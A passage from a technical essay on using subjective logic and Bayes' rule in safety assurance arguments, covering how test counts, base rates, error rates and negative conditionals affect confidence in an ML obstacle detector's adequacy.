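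Adding counts of video frames to counts of cones can raise confidence in a poor detector. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also monitor the cone detector in simulated operation, where they count a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. They combine the opinion from each ten-frame window with the opinion from testing, so frames and cones enter the same total. A detector that missed 40 percent of the cones in every frame, a recall of 0.6, would score ten successes out of ten in a window, or (0.83, 0, 0.17). Adding this to the test counts would slightly raise belief in the detector's performance.

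### Dependent, unrepresentative and reused data

The mapping treats each observation as an independent draw from the conditions of use. In the simulation by Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, the detector got several cones wrong in the same scene, probably because their placement hid some of them from the camera. Because those errors share a cause, they provide less evidence than the same number of errors in separate scenes.

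Survey statisticians adjust for clusters like this by reducing the effective sample size. Suppose, for illustration, that every image showed ten cones and the correlation between outcomes in the same image was one third. They would divide the counts by 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4. The 2,440 cones would then count as 610 independent ones, and confidence that recall is at least 0.95 would fall from 0.93 to about 0.74. A tester could estimate the real cluster size and correlation from the images. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues assume that their windows of frames are independent and leave the correlation between them to later work.

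To account for doubts about the quality of the test data, they add uncertainty to the cone opinion by hand. They give no rule for how much to add, and even a small addition can have a large effect. Suppose the assessor raises u from 0.0008 to 0.05 and scales belief and disbelief down in proportion. With W = 2, the new opinion is equivalent to only 38 observations, and confidence that recall is at least 0.95 drops to about 0.4. An assessor who wants to add uncertainty should therefore first work out how many observations the new opinion is equivalent to.

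Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, derive the adjustment from other measurements. Their classifier recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, which gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They then multiply belief and disbelief by 0.995, their belief that the model is well calibrated, and add the remainder to uncertainty. This raises uncertainty to about 0.01, making the opinion equivalent to one based on about 200 observations instead of 480. They make a similar deduction for gaps in the dataset's coverage, and conclude that a safety engineer should assume a recall of at most 94 percent instead of the measured 98. They add that empirical work is needed to see how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. They give 0.956 to 0.991 as the 95 percent interval before discounting, but for these counts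 that is the 99 percent interval, and the 95 percent interval is about 0.962 to 0.989.

Discounting keeps the ratio of good to bad observations, so it cannot correct a biased sample. If the testers photographed all 2,440 cones in dry weather, a discounted opinion would still centre on dry-weather performance. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that machine-learning components rarely fit a model with a single success rate and independent trials, because their performance depends so much on context. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, and keep counts and a conditional opinion for each. They weight the opinions by how often each situation occurs. When they applied this to an object detector trained on driving images, they found situations where it performed poorly and gaps in the data, both of which the pooled rate had hidden.

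Applied to the cones, with snow on a tenth of journeys and no tests in snow, this gives:

0.9 × (0.9558, 0.0434, 0.0008) + 0.1 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.860, 0.039, 0.101)

Further tests in dry weather can never bring the uncertainty below 0.1, and this is appropriate. But separating the situations leaves fewer observations for each. Three conditions with two values each make eight situations, and some may be so rare that they have almost no data.

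Reusing a test set causes two further problems. If developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on the same images, part of the winning version's score comes from luck with those images, and measuring how much requires new images. The assessor may also count the same test in two branches of an argument. Cumulative fusion, the operator in subjective logic for combining independent sources, in effect adds up their counts. Entering the cone test twice would raise confidence that recall is at least 0.95 from 0.93 to 0.98, with no new images. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that metrics often share a dataset or a model. For dependent evidence they recommend averaging fusion, which leaves an opinion unchanged when it is combined with itself.

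### Should conflicting cases lower certainty?

Under the mapping, u depends only on the total number of cases, so four good cases leave the same uncertainty as two good and two bad. Wang and Singh object to this in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*. They argue that if someone deals with a supplier four times, the certainty should be greatest when all four experiences agree and least when they are evenly split.

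They propose a different measure. Certainty, which replaces 1 − u, is half the area between the Beta curve for the counts and the flat curve for no evidence:

c = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(p) − 1| dp

Here f is the density of Beta(r + 1, s + 1). They then set b to c × (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), give the rest of c to disbelief, and set u to 1 − c. For four cases, certainty is 0.54 if all agree, 0.35 if they split three to one, and 0.29 if they split evenly. Jøsang's mapping gives 0.80 each time with the W = 1 that they attribute to Jøsang, and 0.67 with W = 2. (The abstract of their paper has certainty rising with conflict, but the theorem and the figures in the body have it falling.)

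For the obstacle detector, Wang and Singh's measure gives about (0.75, 0.07, 0.18) for the positive conditional and (0.11, 0.16, 0.73) for the negative one. Both opinions contain far more uncertainty than those from the standard mapping, partly because of conflict and partly because certainty grows more slowly with the number of cases under this measure. Since u no longer equals W/(r + s + W), an assessor cannot use these opinions in software that assumes the standard mapping. Such software would calculate that the positive conditional rests on about 9 cases instead of 48. Wang and Singh provide their own algorithm for recovering the counts.

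Later work in subjective logic answers the objection by measuring conflict separately. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) distinguishes vacuity, which is lack of evidence and equals u, from dissonance, which comes from beliefs that support opposite answers. Equal beliefs on both sides can prevent a decision even when u is zero. For a true-or-false claim, dissonance is twice the smaller of b and d, which gives 0.12 for the positive conditional and 0.4 for the negative one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives a practical reason for keeping the two apart, which is that they call for different responses. Evidence of (50, 50) indicates a text on the boundary between two categories, while (1, 1) indicates a text unlike anything in the training data.

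This reply seems right for opinions about rates, since fifty successes in a hundred trials are good evidence that the rate is near one half. Wang and Singh have a point about small samples, because an evenly split record leaves the rate less precisely known than a one-sided record of the same length. The standard deviation of the Beta curve is 0.19 after two good cases and two bad ones, compared with 0.14 after four good ones. But the standard mapping preserves the counts, so anyone who looks at both the curve and u can see the difference.

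*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) classifies dissonance, like vacuity, as uncertainty that more evidence can reduce. But new evidence reduces dissonance only if it favours one side. More cases from a process that succeeds half the time will leave the dissonance high. A split record can also mean that the assessor has grouped two kinds of case together. For example, the one component that did well with an inadequate test suite may have been sold only in warm countries, where the suite's lack of snow tests did not matter. Separate counts would then be more useful than a lower figure for certainty, though three cases are too few to divide.

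## Choosing base rates and converting test error rates into conditionals

The obstacle detector's manufacturer has records of only three components with inadequate test suites, and these gave the negative conditional (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The base rate a adds a × u to the projected probability, where u is the uncertainty. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the negative conditional's projected probability from 0.40 to 0.56. The same change adds less than 0.02 for the positive conditional, which is based on 48 cases and has an uncertainty of only 0.04.

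With no evidence, the projected probability is the base rate. Jøsang and O’Hara (2010), in *Multiplication of Multinomial Subjective Opinions*, give the example of a person picked at random in a developed country, who is almost certainly immune to tetanus because most people there are. Nobody has tested this person, so the opinion is vacuous, but its projected probability is nearly 1. That is reasonable here because the base rate comes from population data.

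### Frequencies and equal shares

Pope and Jøsang separate events that can recur from events that can happen only once. For recurring events, they recommend using an observed frequency, such as the share of a population that has a disease. This still takes judgement. For example, a health department working from hospital and clinic records must decide whether those records reflect the true number of infections.

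The assessor must also decide which population to count. Suppose 70 of a manufacturer's last 100 candidate components proved adequate, meaning they could stay within their missed-detection limits. Ten of the 100 had a new type of camera, and only 3 of those proved adequate. If the next component has the new camera, the assessor could use either 0.7 or 0.3 as its base rate, since both are observed frequencies. The smaller group is more like the next component but contains few cases, and a group that also matched its supplier and design team might contain none. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and Pope and Jøsang's rule does not resolve it.

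Subjective logic allows a compromise. The assessor can take the base rate from the other 90 components, of which 67 proved adequate, and count only the 10 with the new camera as evidence. With a prior weight of 2, this gives the opinion (0.25, 0.58, 0.17, a = 0.74), which has a projected probability of 0.37. With a weight of 10, the projected probability is 0.52. The assessor still has to decide how much the larger group should count, but the prior weight makes that decision explicit.

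For an event that can happen only once, Pope and Jøsang prescribe a base rate of 1/k for each of k hypotheses when exactly one must be true, and they strongly discourage any other value. They base this on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nobody knows of a reason to favour one. A true-or-false statement usually gets a base rate of 1/2.

The value of k depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. With two hypotheses, adequate and inadequate, a component's adequacy gets a base rate of 1/2. An engineer who splits "inadequate" into three, according to whether the main fault is in the camera, the software or the training data, has four hypotheses and gives adequacy 1/4. Pope and Jøsang try to prevent this by telling analysts to consider the complete set of possibilities. In their example, if nobody knows how common the blood types are, type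 AB gets a base rate of 1/4 because there are four types, not 1/2 for "AB or not AB". But a geneticist could list six genotypes, only one of which produces type AB, and give it 1/6. There is no standard list of the ways a system can be unsafe.

Equal shares can also contradict each other. For example, the claims that a system fails less than once in ten hours and that it fails less than once in a billion hours are each either true or false, so each gets 1/2. Any system that meets the second limit also meets the first, so giving both claims the same probability implies that the failure rate has no chance of lying between the two limits, which nobody believes.

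Jøsang's later work is less strict. In *Base Rates for Belief Functions*, Jøsang, O'Hara and O'Grady (2010) keep 1/k for cases where nothing else is known, but they point out that with two outcomes, "infected" and "not infected", it would give a patient who has just walked into a clinic a 0.5 chance of having the disease. For one-off events, they let the analyst base the rate on intuition or the nature of the phenomenon.

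The troop-movement example in Jøsang's 2008 article also departs from the 2005 rule. Its three hypotheses (no aggression, a minor operation and an invasion) concern a single event, yet they have base rates of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With these base rates, no aggression is the most likely plan, at 0.54. With base rates of a third each and the same observations, no aggression drops to 0.21, a minor operation becomes the most likely at 0.42, and an invasion rises from 0.15 to 0.38. Equal base rates favour aggression from the start, because they assume the neighbour is twice as likely to be planning an attack as not. For a safety claim, a frequency from a roughly similar group, with its defects stated, seems a better starting point than 1/k.

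### From error rates to conditionals

Evidence about a component often comes from a test or review whose error rates somebody has measured. Write E for the statement that the component passed. The error rates then give p(E|C), the share of adequate components that pass, and p(E|not-C), the share of inadequate components that pass. Deduction needs the probabilities the other way round. Jøsang obtains both from Bayes' rule, where a is the base rate of C:

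p(C|E) = a × p(E|C) / [a × p(E|C) + (1 − a) × p(E|not-C)]

p(C|not-E) = a × [1 − p(E|C)] / {a × [1 − p(E|C)] + (1 − a) × [1 − p(E|not-C)]}

Suppose a design review passes 95 percent of adequate components and 10 percent of inadequate ones, and 70 percent of components are adequate beforehand. For 1,000 components, the numbers are:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 665 | 35 | 700 |
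| Inadequate | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

Of the 695 components that pass, 665 are adequate, so the positive conditional is 0.957. Of the 305 that fail, 35 are adequate, so the negative conditional is 0.115. The base rate matters even when the error rates are known exactly. If only 30 percent of components are adequate, as with the new camera, the conditionals fall to 0.803 and 0.023.

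Jøsang gives a more extreme case. A medical test detects 99.99 percent of infections and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of healthy people. A positive result means a 91 percent chance of infection in a population where 1 percent are infected, but a 9 percent chance where 0.01 percent are infected. Treating p(C|E) as if it were p(E|C) is called the base rate fallacy in medicine and the prosecutor's fallacy in court.

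This route replaces a guess at the negative conditional with a calculation. It also eases the shortage of cases that made the count-based estimate so uncertain. Engineers can measure the review's error rates by planting known faults and counting how many it misses, so the manufacturer doesn't have to put inadequate components into service. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the review look better than it is.

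The 10 percent is also an average over different kinds of fault. Suppose the review lets through 2 percent of components with design faults and 50 percent of those that fail only in rare weather. The average is 10 percent if five in six inadequate components have design faults. If the two kinds were equally common, the average would be 26 percent, and the positive conditional would fall from 0.957 to 0.895. Pope and Jøsang state that p(E|not-C) must equal the plain average of the rates for the alternative hypotheses. That is correct only if the alternatives have equal base rates, so an assessor who knows how frequent the different faults are should weight the average by those frequencies.

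The assessor also can't choose the base rate of E freely, because the two error rates and the base rate of C already imply that 69.5 percent of components pass. Pope and Jøsang suggest a base rate of 1/2 for most true-or-false evidence. With that figure, the same conditionals would give a component a 0.54 chance of being adequate before anyone has seen its review result, although the assessor started from 0.70.

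### Two slips in the published examples

The conversion is easy to get wrong. In the infection example above, Pope and Jøsang reversed a conditional, which nearly doubled their answer.

They make a different slip in their next example, where they swap a test's two error rates. The disease affects one person in a hundred, and the test has a false positive rate of 1 percent and a false negative rate of 2 percent. So p(E|C) = 0.98 and p(E|not-C) = 0.01, but they write 0.99 and 0.02. They conclude that a person who tests positive has a one in three chance of having the disease. With the rates they describe, the chance is 0.0098/0.0197, or almost one in two.

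The same swap in the design review would change the pass rates to 90 percent of adequate components and 5 percent of inadequate ones. The positive conditional would rise from 0.957 to 0.977, cutting the remaining doubt nearly in half. The phrase "false positive" is also risky in a safety questionnaire, because some engineers take a positive result to mean that the test found a fault, while others take it to mean that the component passed. It is safer to ask what share of inadequate components pass.

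### How much uncertainty the converted conditionals have

Bayes' rule produces single probabilities, but deduction requires opinions as inputs. Jøsang keeps the probability fixed and converts as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty, stopping when one of them reaches zero. With a base rate of 0.7, disbelief reaches zero first for a positive conditional of 0.957, which gives the opinion (belief, disbelief, uncertainty) = (0.856, 0, 0.144). The negative conditional of 0.115 becomes (0, 0.836, 0.164).

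These uncertainties measure how poorly the test separates adequate components from inadequate ones. For a test that adequate components pass more often than inadequate ones, the uncertainty u after a pass is p(E|not-C)/p(E), which is 0.10/0.695 in this case. If inadequate components passed as often as adequate ones, the ratio would be 1 and the opinion would be vacuous, which is right because such a test gives no information.

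The uncertainty of 0.144 does not reflect how much data lies behind the error rates, because the rule uses only the projected probabilities of the conditionals it starts from and ignores any uncertainty in them. Suppose the 10 percent pass rate came from 2 passes among 20 inadequate components. The usual 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent, which puts the positive conditional between 0.87 and 0.99. The uncertainty would still be 0.144, the same as with 2,000 passes among 20,000. An assessor with small samples should therefore also report the conditionals at both ends of the interval.

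### Counting each piece of evidence once

The base rate in the conversion must describe components before the review. In the service record used for the counts earlier, 46 of 51 released components stayed within their limits, a rate of 0.90. If all 51 had to pass the review before release, 0.90 is already the probability of adequacy given a pass, so it can't also be the base rate.

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and a piece of evidence multiplies them by p(E|C)/p(E|not-C). For a pass in the review, this factor is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. An assessor who starts from the record's odds of 46 to 5 and then enters the pass as evidence counts the review twice and gets odds of about 87 to 1, or a probability of 0.989. This double counting shrinks the doubt from nearly 10 percent to about 1 percent. Dividing 46/5 by 9.5 instead gives the odds before the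 review, which correspond to a base rate of only 0.49.

Pope and Jøsang advise anyone with a reason for an unusual base rate for a one-off event to keep the equal shares and enter the reason as a separate item of evidence, so that others can see it and it counts only once. This is good practice for record-keeping, but under Bayes' rule it doesn't change the result. An assessor can start from 0.7 because of the team's good history, or start from 0.5 and enter the history as evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. Either way, a pass in the review raises the probability to 0.957.

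It does make a difference in Pope and Jøsang's own method, which forms a separate opinion about the hypothesis from each item of evidence and then combines the opinions by cumulative fusion, adding their equivalent counts. Under Jøsang's maximum-uncertainty rule, the team's history gives (0.4, 0, 0.6) and the review gives (0.81, 0, 0.19). Fusing them gives (0.83, 0, 0.17), which projects to 0.92 instead of 0.957. Adding counts suits several samples of the same rate, but independent items of evidence about a single fact should each multiply its odds. An assessor who follows the advice about base rates should therefore combine the evidence with Bayes' rule before converting the result into an opinion.

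### Asking from cause to effect

When nobody has measured the error rates, experts have to estimate them, and the direction of the question affects the answer. Pope and Jøsang advise asking from cause to effect. Some evidence is a symptom of the hypothesis, as a soggy lawn is of rain. For this kind, which they call derivative, the questions should be:

- If the hypothesis is true, how likely is the evidence?
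- If the hypothesis is false, how likely is the evidence?

Other evidence is a cause of the hypothesized event, as a low-pressure system is a cause of rain. In these cases, the expert should estimate the probability of the hypothesis twice, first supposing that the evidence is true and then that it is false. These estimates are the two conditionals, so no conversion is needed.

Their example of a symptom comes from *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004), a paper on detecting deception. Analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and wonder whether the country has a nuclear enrichment programme. An analyst who is asked how likely a programme is given krypton may think of krypton as a by-product of enrichment and answer "very likely". If the same analyst is asked how likely krypton is without a programme, they have a reason to look for other sources, and may remember that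 oil companies use the gas to find leaks in pipelines.

To put invented numbers on this, let krypton be 90 percent likely with a programme and let the base rate of a programme be 10 percent. If krypton is 2 percent likely without a programme, detecting it makes a programme 83 percent likely. If pipeline testing raises the 2 percent to 50, the answer is 17 percent. (Radioactive krypton is in reality a sign of reprocessing spent fuel, and enriching fresh uranium doesn't produce it. A physicist asked how likely krypton is with an enrichment programme would have pointed this out, which is another argument for the wording.)

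Pope and Jøsang's example of a cause, taken from a 1972 article by J. Zlotnick, is President Kennedy's public warning in 1962 that the United States would regard Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba as a grave threat. An analyst might be asked how likely the warning would be if the Soviets were shipping missiles, and how likely if they weren't. The analyst may well find it more likely if they were, and conclude that the warning is evidence of missiles. Kennedy, however, meant it as a deterrent. If the analyst is instead asked how likely shipments are with and without the warning, the answer will probably be that the warning makes them less likely. Pope and Jøsang prefer this second wording.

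This example is less convincing than the first. A president is more likely to issue such a warning when he already suspects shipments, so the warning is evidence of shipments as well as a deterrent. Deduction requires the probability of missiles for someone who learns of the warning. That probability depends on both effects, but the preferred wording draws attention only to deterrence. The Soviet Union did send the missiles. The same ambiguity arises in engineering when a worried manager orders an extra inspection. The inspection improves the component, but the manager's decision to order it suggests that something is wrong.

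Most evidence in an assurance argument consists of test and review results, which are symptoms of a component's quality, so the advice is easy to apply. The premise that a test suite covers the operating conditions is harder to classify, because coverage neither causes good detection nor results from it. *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, by Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, classifies evidence without a suitable causal link as derivative. The assessor would therefore have to ask how likely it is that the suite has good coverage, given that the component later stays within its limit. Few engineers would know how to answer that, so the direct question seems better for this step.

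Pope and colleagues also expect analysts who are asked a question in the unnatural direction to answer the natural one without noticing, giving p(C|E) instead of p(E|C). They base this on how people reason about causes and do not test it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, report a relevant experiment. Participants considered a test that catches every case of a disease but also flags 10 percent of healthy people, in a population where 1 percent have the disease. They chose which of 90, 10, 50 or 89 percent was closest to the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease. The exact figure is 9.2 percent, but the average answer was 85 percent.

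This result shows that people neglect base rates, but not that they confuse a conditional with its inverse. Anyone who did would have answered 100 percent, since the test catches every case, and 100 was not among the options. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a more charitable explanation: people report how strongly the test result supports the disease instead of how probable the disease is. Even if so, the number they give can't be used as a conditional. The participants had both error rates and the base rate and still overestimated the answer about ninefold, which is a good reason to ask experts for the error rates and calculate the conditional in a spreadsheet.

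### Weighing the evidence before assigning confidence

A positive conditional of 0.957 does not show how much the review contributed, because the component already had a 0.70 chance of being adequate. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore weigh each piece of evidence before they use p(C|E) as their confidence in the claim. One of their measures, which they attribute to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, is:

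Good(C, E) = log [p(E|C) / p(E|not-C)]

The measure is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim. With logarithms to base 10, a pass in the design review scores log 9.5, or 0.98, and a failure scores log(0.05/0.90), or −1.26. A pass scores only 0.04 on a test that 99 percent of adequate components and 90 percent of inadequate ones pass. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so assessors who disagree about it can still agree about the weight of the evidence.

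For the same reason, a high score does not justify confidence by itself. If only 1 percent of components were adequate before the review, a pass would still score 0.98, but a component that passed would have only a 9 percent chance of being adequate.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest setting a threshold by experimenting with numbers, and the threshold has to suit the measure. In their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), an expert starts out neutral about a claim, at 0.5, and becomes confident, at 0.9, on seeing the evidence. They score this change with Keynes's measure, log [p(C|E)/p(C)], and call the result, 0.26, "rather lukewarm". But an expert who starts at 0.5 cannot score more than log 2, or 0.30, on that measure, even after becoming certain. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change, about as much as it gives for a pass in the design review.

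Bloomfield and Rushby see value in using several measures because each requires different judgements. To use Good's, the assessor must consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Keynes's can be used to check the assessor's probabilities for consistency, since Bayes' rule requires p(C|E)/p(C) to equal p(E|C)/p(E). Suppose an expert gives p(C|E) = 0.9, p(C) = 0.7, p(E|C) = 0.95 and p(E) = 0.9. The ratios are then 1.29 and 1.06, so the expert needs to revise at least one of the four probabilities.

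Scores on Good's measure add up only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both among adequate components and among inadequate ones. Suppose a component passes a second review with the same error rates. If the two reviews are independent in this sense, the probability that the component is adequate rises from 0.957 to 0.995. But suppose the second team uses the same checklist and, of the components the first team passed, passes all the adequate ones and 80 percent of the inadequate ones. The second pass then adds 0.10 to the score instead of 0.98, and the probability rises only to 0.965. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend looking for further evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the first evidence. After successful tests, they suggest static analysis, which examines the code without running it, rather than more tests.

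## What to assume about the conclusion when the premise is false

In Cyra and Górski's method, whoever writes an argument must state, for each step, how a false premise would affect the conclusion. Their examples come from an argument about PIPS, a system that uses data from medical devices to provide personalised health services. One step concludes that the data are valid because the devices and transmission channels are reliable. If the devices are unreliable, the assessor rejects the conclusion. Another step reaches the same conclusion from the devices' conformity with the European Medical Devices Directive. A device that does not conform may still send valid data, so the assessor learns nothing about the data from its failure to conform.

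Cyra and Górski call the reliability step an NSC-argument because its premises are necessary and sufficient conditions for the conclusion. They call the conformity step an SC-argument because its premises are only sufficient. A false premise therefore leads to disbelief in the conclusion of an NSC-argument, but only to uncertainty about the conclusion of an SC-argument.

### Necessary and merely sufficient premises

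Write b_W for the belief that the warrant is sound, and bᵢ and dᵢ for belief and disbelief in premise i. If the premises are necessary, the rule is:

b_C = b_W × b₁ × … × bₙ

d_C = b_W × [1 − (1 − d₁) × … × (1 − dₙ)]

If the premises are merely sufficient, belief in the conclusion, b_C, is still the product of the beliefs in the warrant and the premises, but disbelief, d_C, is zero, and the remainder is uncertainty. For example, suppose two premises each have belief, disbelief and uncertainty of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and belief in the warrant is 0.95. Belief in the conclusion is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.608 under either rule. If the premises are necessary, disbelief is 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.18, so the opinion is (0.61, 0.18, 0.21), compared with (0.61, 0, 0.39) if they are merely sufficient.

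Cyra and Górski also allow for steps in which losing a premise only weakens the conclusion. In their example, several specialists each report on part of a person's body, and the reports together support the conclusion that the person is healthy. For such steps they multiply b_W by a weighted average of the beliefs in the premises, and do the same with the disbeliefs. If one of three equally weighted reports is false and everything else is certain, the result is (0.67, 0.33, 0).

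Herd and colleagues use a negative conditional of (0, 1, 0), which makes every premise necessary. Their method differs from the NSC rule in one respect. If a single premise has a disbelief of 0.1, their method passes the full 0.1 to the conclusion. The NSC rule passes 0.095, on the grounds that someone who doubts the warrant should also doubt the refutation. That rationale seems right, but the rule uses the same figure for the warrant whether the premise is true or false. An engineer may be sure that reliable devices are necessary for valid data and much less sure that they are sufficient. A pair of conditionals can record that difference.

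Inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B" is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this fallacy when they explain how their software marks claims as true, false or unsupported. When a premise is false, the software marks the parent claim as unsupported. Herd and colleagues do not commit the fallacy, because they openly adopt the conservative assumption that a conclusion is true only if its premises are. But the assumption doesn't hold for every step in their argument. For example, a goal can be true even if the evidence offered for it is worthless.

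To check whether a premise is necessary, an assessor can try to describe a situation in which the premise is false but the conclusion is true. This is easy for the obstacle detector, which may work in snow even if nobody tested it there. It is much harder for a premise such as "the camera delivers usable images". Premises about the system itself are often necessary, and premises about the evidence for it seldom are.

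Some disbelief in the conclusion is still reasonable if the test suite has a gap, even though the premise is not necessary, so complete ignorance need not be the right answer. Jøsang explains conditionals with a test from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, in which you add the supposition to your beliefs and then consider whether to believe the conclusion. If the reviewers add "the test suite has a gap" to what they know about the project, the gap may be a sign of haste that also affected the design.

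### Why a blank is not cautious

Entering the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1) as the negative conditional looks modest, but if the software then computes a consistent base rate for C, the result is the most optimistic of the usual choices. Let the positive conditional be (b1, d1, u1). With b2 = 0 and u2 = 1, the formula for the consistent base rate becomes:

a_C = a_P × b1 / [1 − a_P × u1 − (1 − a_P)] = b1 / (1 − u1) = b1 / (b1 + d1)

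The negative conditional projects to a_C because it is pure uncertainty. The positive conditional projects to b1 + a_C × u1, which also equals a_C because b1 = a_C × (b1 + d1). Since the two projected probabilities are equal, the premise is irrelevant, and C projects to a_C = b1/(b1 + d1) whatever the belief about P. The earlier example in which a vacuous premise led to certainty was the special case with d1 = 0.

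For the obstacle detector, the records gave a positive conditional of (0.90, 0.06, 0.04), and the reviewers' opinion about the test suite projects to 0.85. The projected probability that the component stays within its limit is then:

| Negative conditional | Consistent base rate | Base rate fixed at 0.5 | Consistent base rate, test suite certainly inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, (0, 0, 1) | 0.938 | 0.857 | 0.938 |
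| From the three recorded cases, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.861 | 0.842 | 0.482 |
| Full disbelief, (0, 1, 0) | 0.781 | 0.782 | 0 |

The 0.938 is 45/48, the success rate of the components with adequate test suites. The formula fills the gap in the records with this rate, which amounts to assuming that inadequately tested components do just as well. A manufacturer that deleted its three unwelcome cases would raise its figure from 0.861 to 0.938.

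Fixing the base rate at 0.5 removes most of this effect, and the premise matters again. Leaving the entry blank still gives a higher figure than using the records, because one good case and two bad ones suggest a probability below 0.5. A blank entry with a fixed base rate is cautious only if that base rate is below the true probability of C given a false premise, which nobody knows.

The problem is visible in the full opinion. Deduction gives (0.72, 0.05, 0.23) with a blank negative conditional and the consistent base rate, and (0.73, 0.15, 0.12) with full disbelief. Belief in the conclusion is almost identical, but the projected probabilities differ by nearly 16 percentage points. An organisation that accepts or rejects systems on belief alone would hardly notice which negative conditional the assessor chose. One that uses projected probabilities should not compute a base rate from a blank.

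### Ways to write down a cautious assumption

Herd and colleagues advise a conservative prior when data are sparse, and its simplest form is their own (0, 1, 0). No data can revise this dogmatic opinion, because Jøsang's rule for combining independent opinions weights each one by the other's uncertainty, and this opinion has zero uncertainty. It also conflicts with the manufacturer's records, which include one component that stayed within its limit despite an inadequate test suite.

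A less extreme choice is (0, 0.8, 0.2). With a prior weight W of 2, its disbelief is equivalent to W × d/u = 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 failures that nobody has observed. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion projects to a probability of 0.1 and corresponds to a Beta(1, 9) distribution.

The assessor can also get Beta(1, 9) without inventing any failures. A vacuous opinion with base rate a = 0.1 and W = 10 gives the same curve, because W × a = 1 and W × (1 − a) = 9. The table compares how these priors respond to the three real cases and to a hypothetical record of twenty inadequately tested components that all did well.

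| Prior for the negative conditional | Before any data | After 1 good and 2 bad | After 20 good |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.2), a = 0.5, W = 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| (0, 0, 1), a = 0.1, W = 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| (0, 0, 1), a = 0.1, W = 2 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.92 |

The last row shows why a low base rate needs a larger W. With the usual weight of 2, observing three cases, two of them bad, more than doubles the projected probability.

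The two middle rows agree in every column, but the opinions behind them differ. After the three real cases, the prior with invented failures has become (0.08, 0.77, 0.15), which looks like eleven observations, most of them failures. The prior with the low base rate has become (0.08, 0.15, 0.77), which correctly shows that hardly anything is known. Invented failures can also be miscounted. If two branches of an argument each include the prior and someone later fuses their opinions, the eight invented failures become sixteen. A colleague whose software uses a W of 10 would read the prior, (0, 0.8, 0.2), as forty failures.

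The low base rate causes its own problem at the deduction step. A tool that computes a consistent base rate discards the 0.1 and goes back to 0.938. If the assessor forces the tool to keep 0.1, the positive conditional must use it too, because the deduction operator allows only one base rate for C. If the tool also has a single setting for W, 45 good cases and 3 bad ones project to 46/58, or 0.79, and the overall result drops to 0.69. The caution meant for inadequately tested components then also lowers the estimate for adequately tested ones, which have a good record.

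The practical approach is to document the prior as a base rate of 0.1 with a weight of 10, and convert it to (0, 0.8, 0.2) with a base rate of 0.5 just before deduction. The result for the obstacle detector is about 0.80 under this prior, compared with 0.78 under full disbelief. The prior is therefore only slightly less cautious than full disbelief and, unlike full disbelief, can be corrected by data.

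The assessor can choose the number of invented failures by asking an expert how many inadequately tested components would have to do well, with none doing badly, before the expert would give the next one an even chance of doing well. With a W of 2 and a base rate of 0.5, s real successes offset s invented failures and return the projected probability to one half, so the expert's answer is s. An answer of eight gives (0, 0.8, 0.2).

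### When disbelief is the optimistic choice

When a premise is false, assigning high disbelief to the conclusion is cautious only if the conclusion is favourable to the system. Assurance arguments also contain unfavourable claims. In Assurance 2.0, the method of Bloomfield and Rushby, reviewers attach objections, called defeaters, to an argument, and an objection can have its own supporting argument. Suppose a reviewer objects that the detector fails in heavy snow, on the premise that a winter trial recorded missed obstacles. Nobody has run a winter trial, so the premise is false. With a negative conditional of (0, 1, 0), the objection is then certainly false, and the detector is cleared for snow only because nobody tested it there.

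Bloomfield and Rushby treat an objection with a false premise as unsupported, and a claim that faces an unsupported objection as unsupported too. The reviewer then has to find evidence against the objection itself. This matters most for what they call exact defeaters, which state the precise opposite of the claim they attack. An author can argue that a system is safe by attaching the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" and refuting it. If a false premise were enough to refute a conclusion, the author could establish safety by refuting one bad argument that the system is unsafe.

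When a conclusion asserts a hazard, the cautious negative conditional has high belief, because it assumes that the hazard is present if the premise is false. A tool that fills in (0, 1, 0) by default therefore needs information about whether the conclusion asserts a hazard, which a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation does not normally record.

Full disbelief in C when P is false also stops being cautious when someone uses Bayes' rule to reason from the conclusion back to the premise. If p(C|not-P) is zero, C can be true only when P is, so p(P|C) is 1. If the obstacle detector has now stayed within its limit for several years in service, full disbelief would make it certain that the test suite covered the operating conditions. Jøsang's procedure for inverting conditionals would return the dogmatic opinion (1, 0, 0). With a base rate of 0.5 for P and a positive conditional of 0.92, the recorded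 negative conditional of 0.40 would put the probability of an adequate test suite at only 0.70. Even a negative conditional of (0, 0.8, 0.2), which projects to 0.10, would put it at 0.90.

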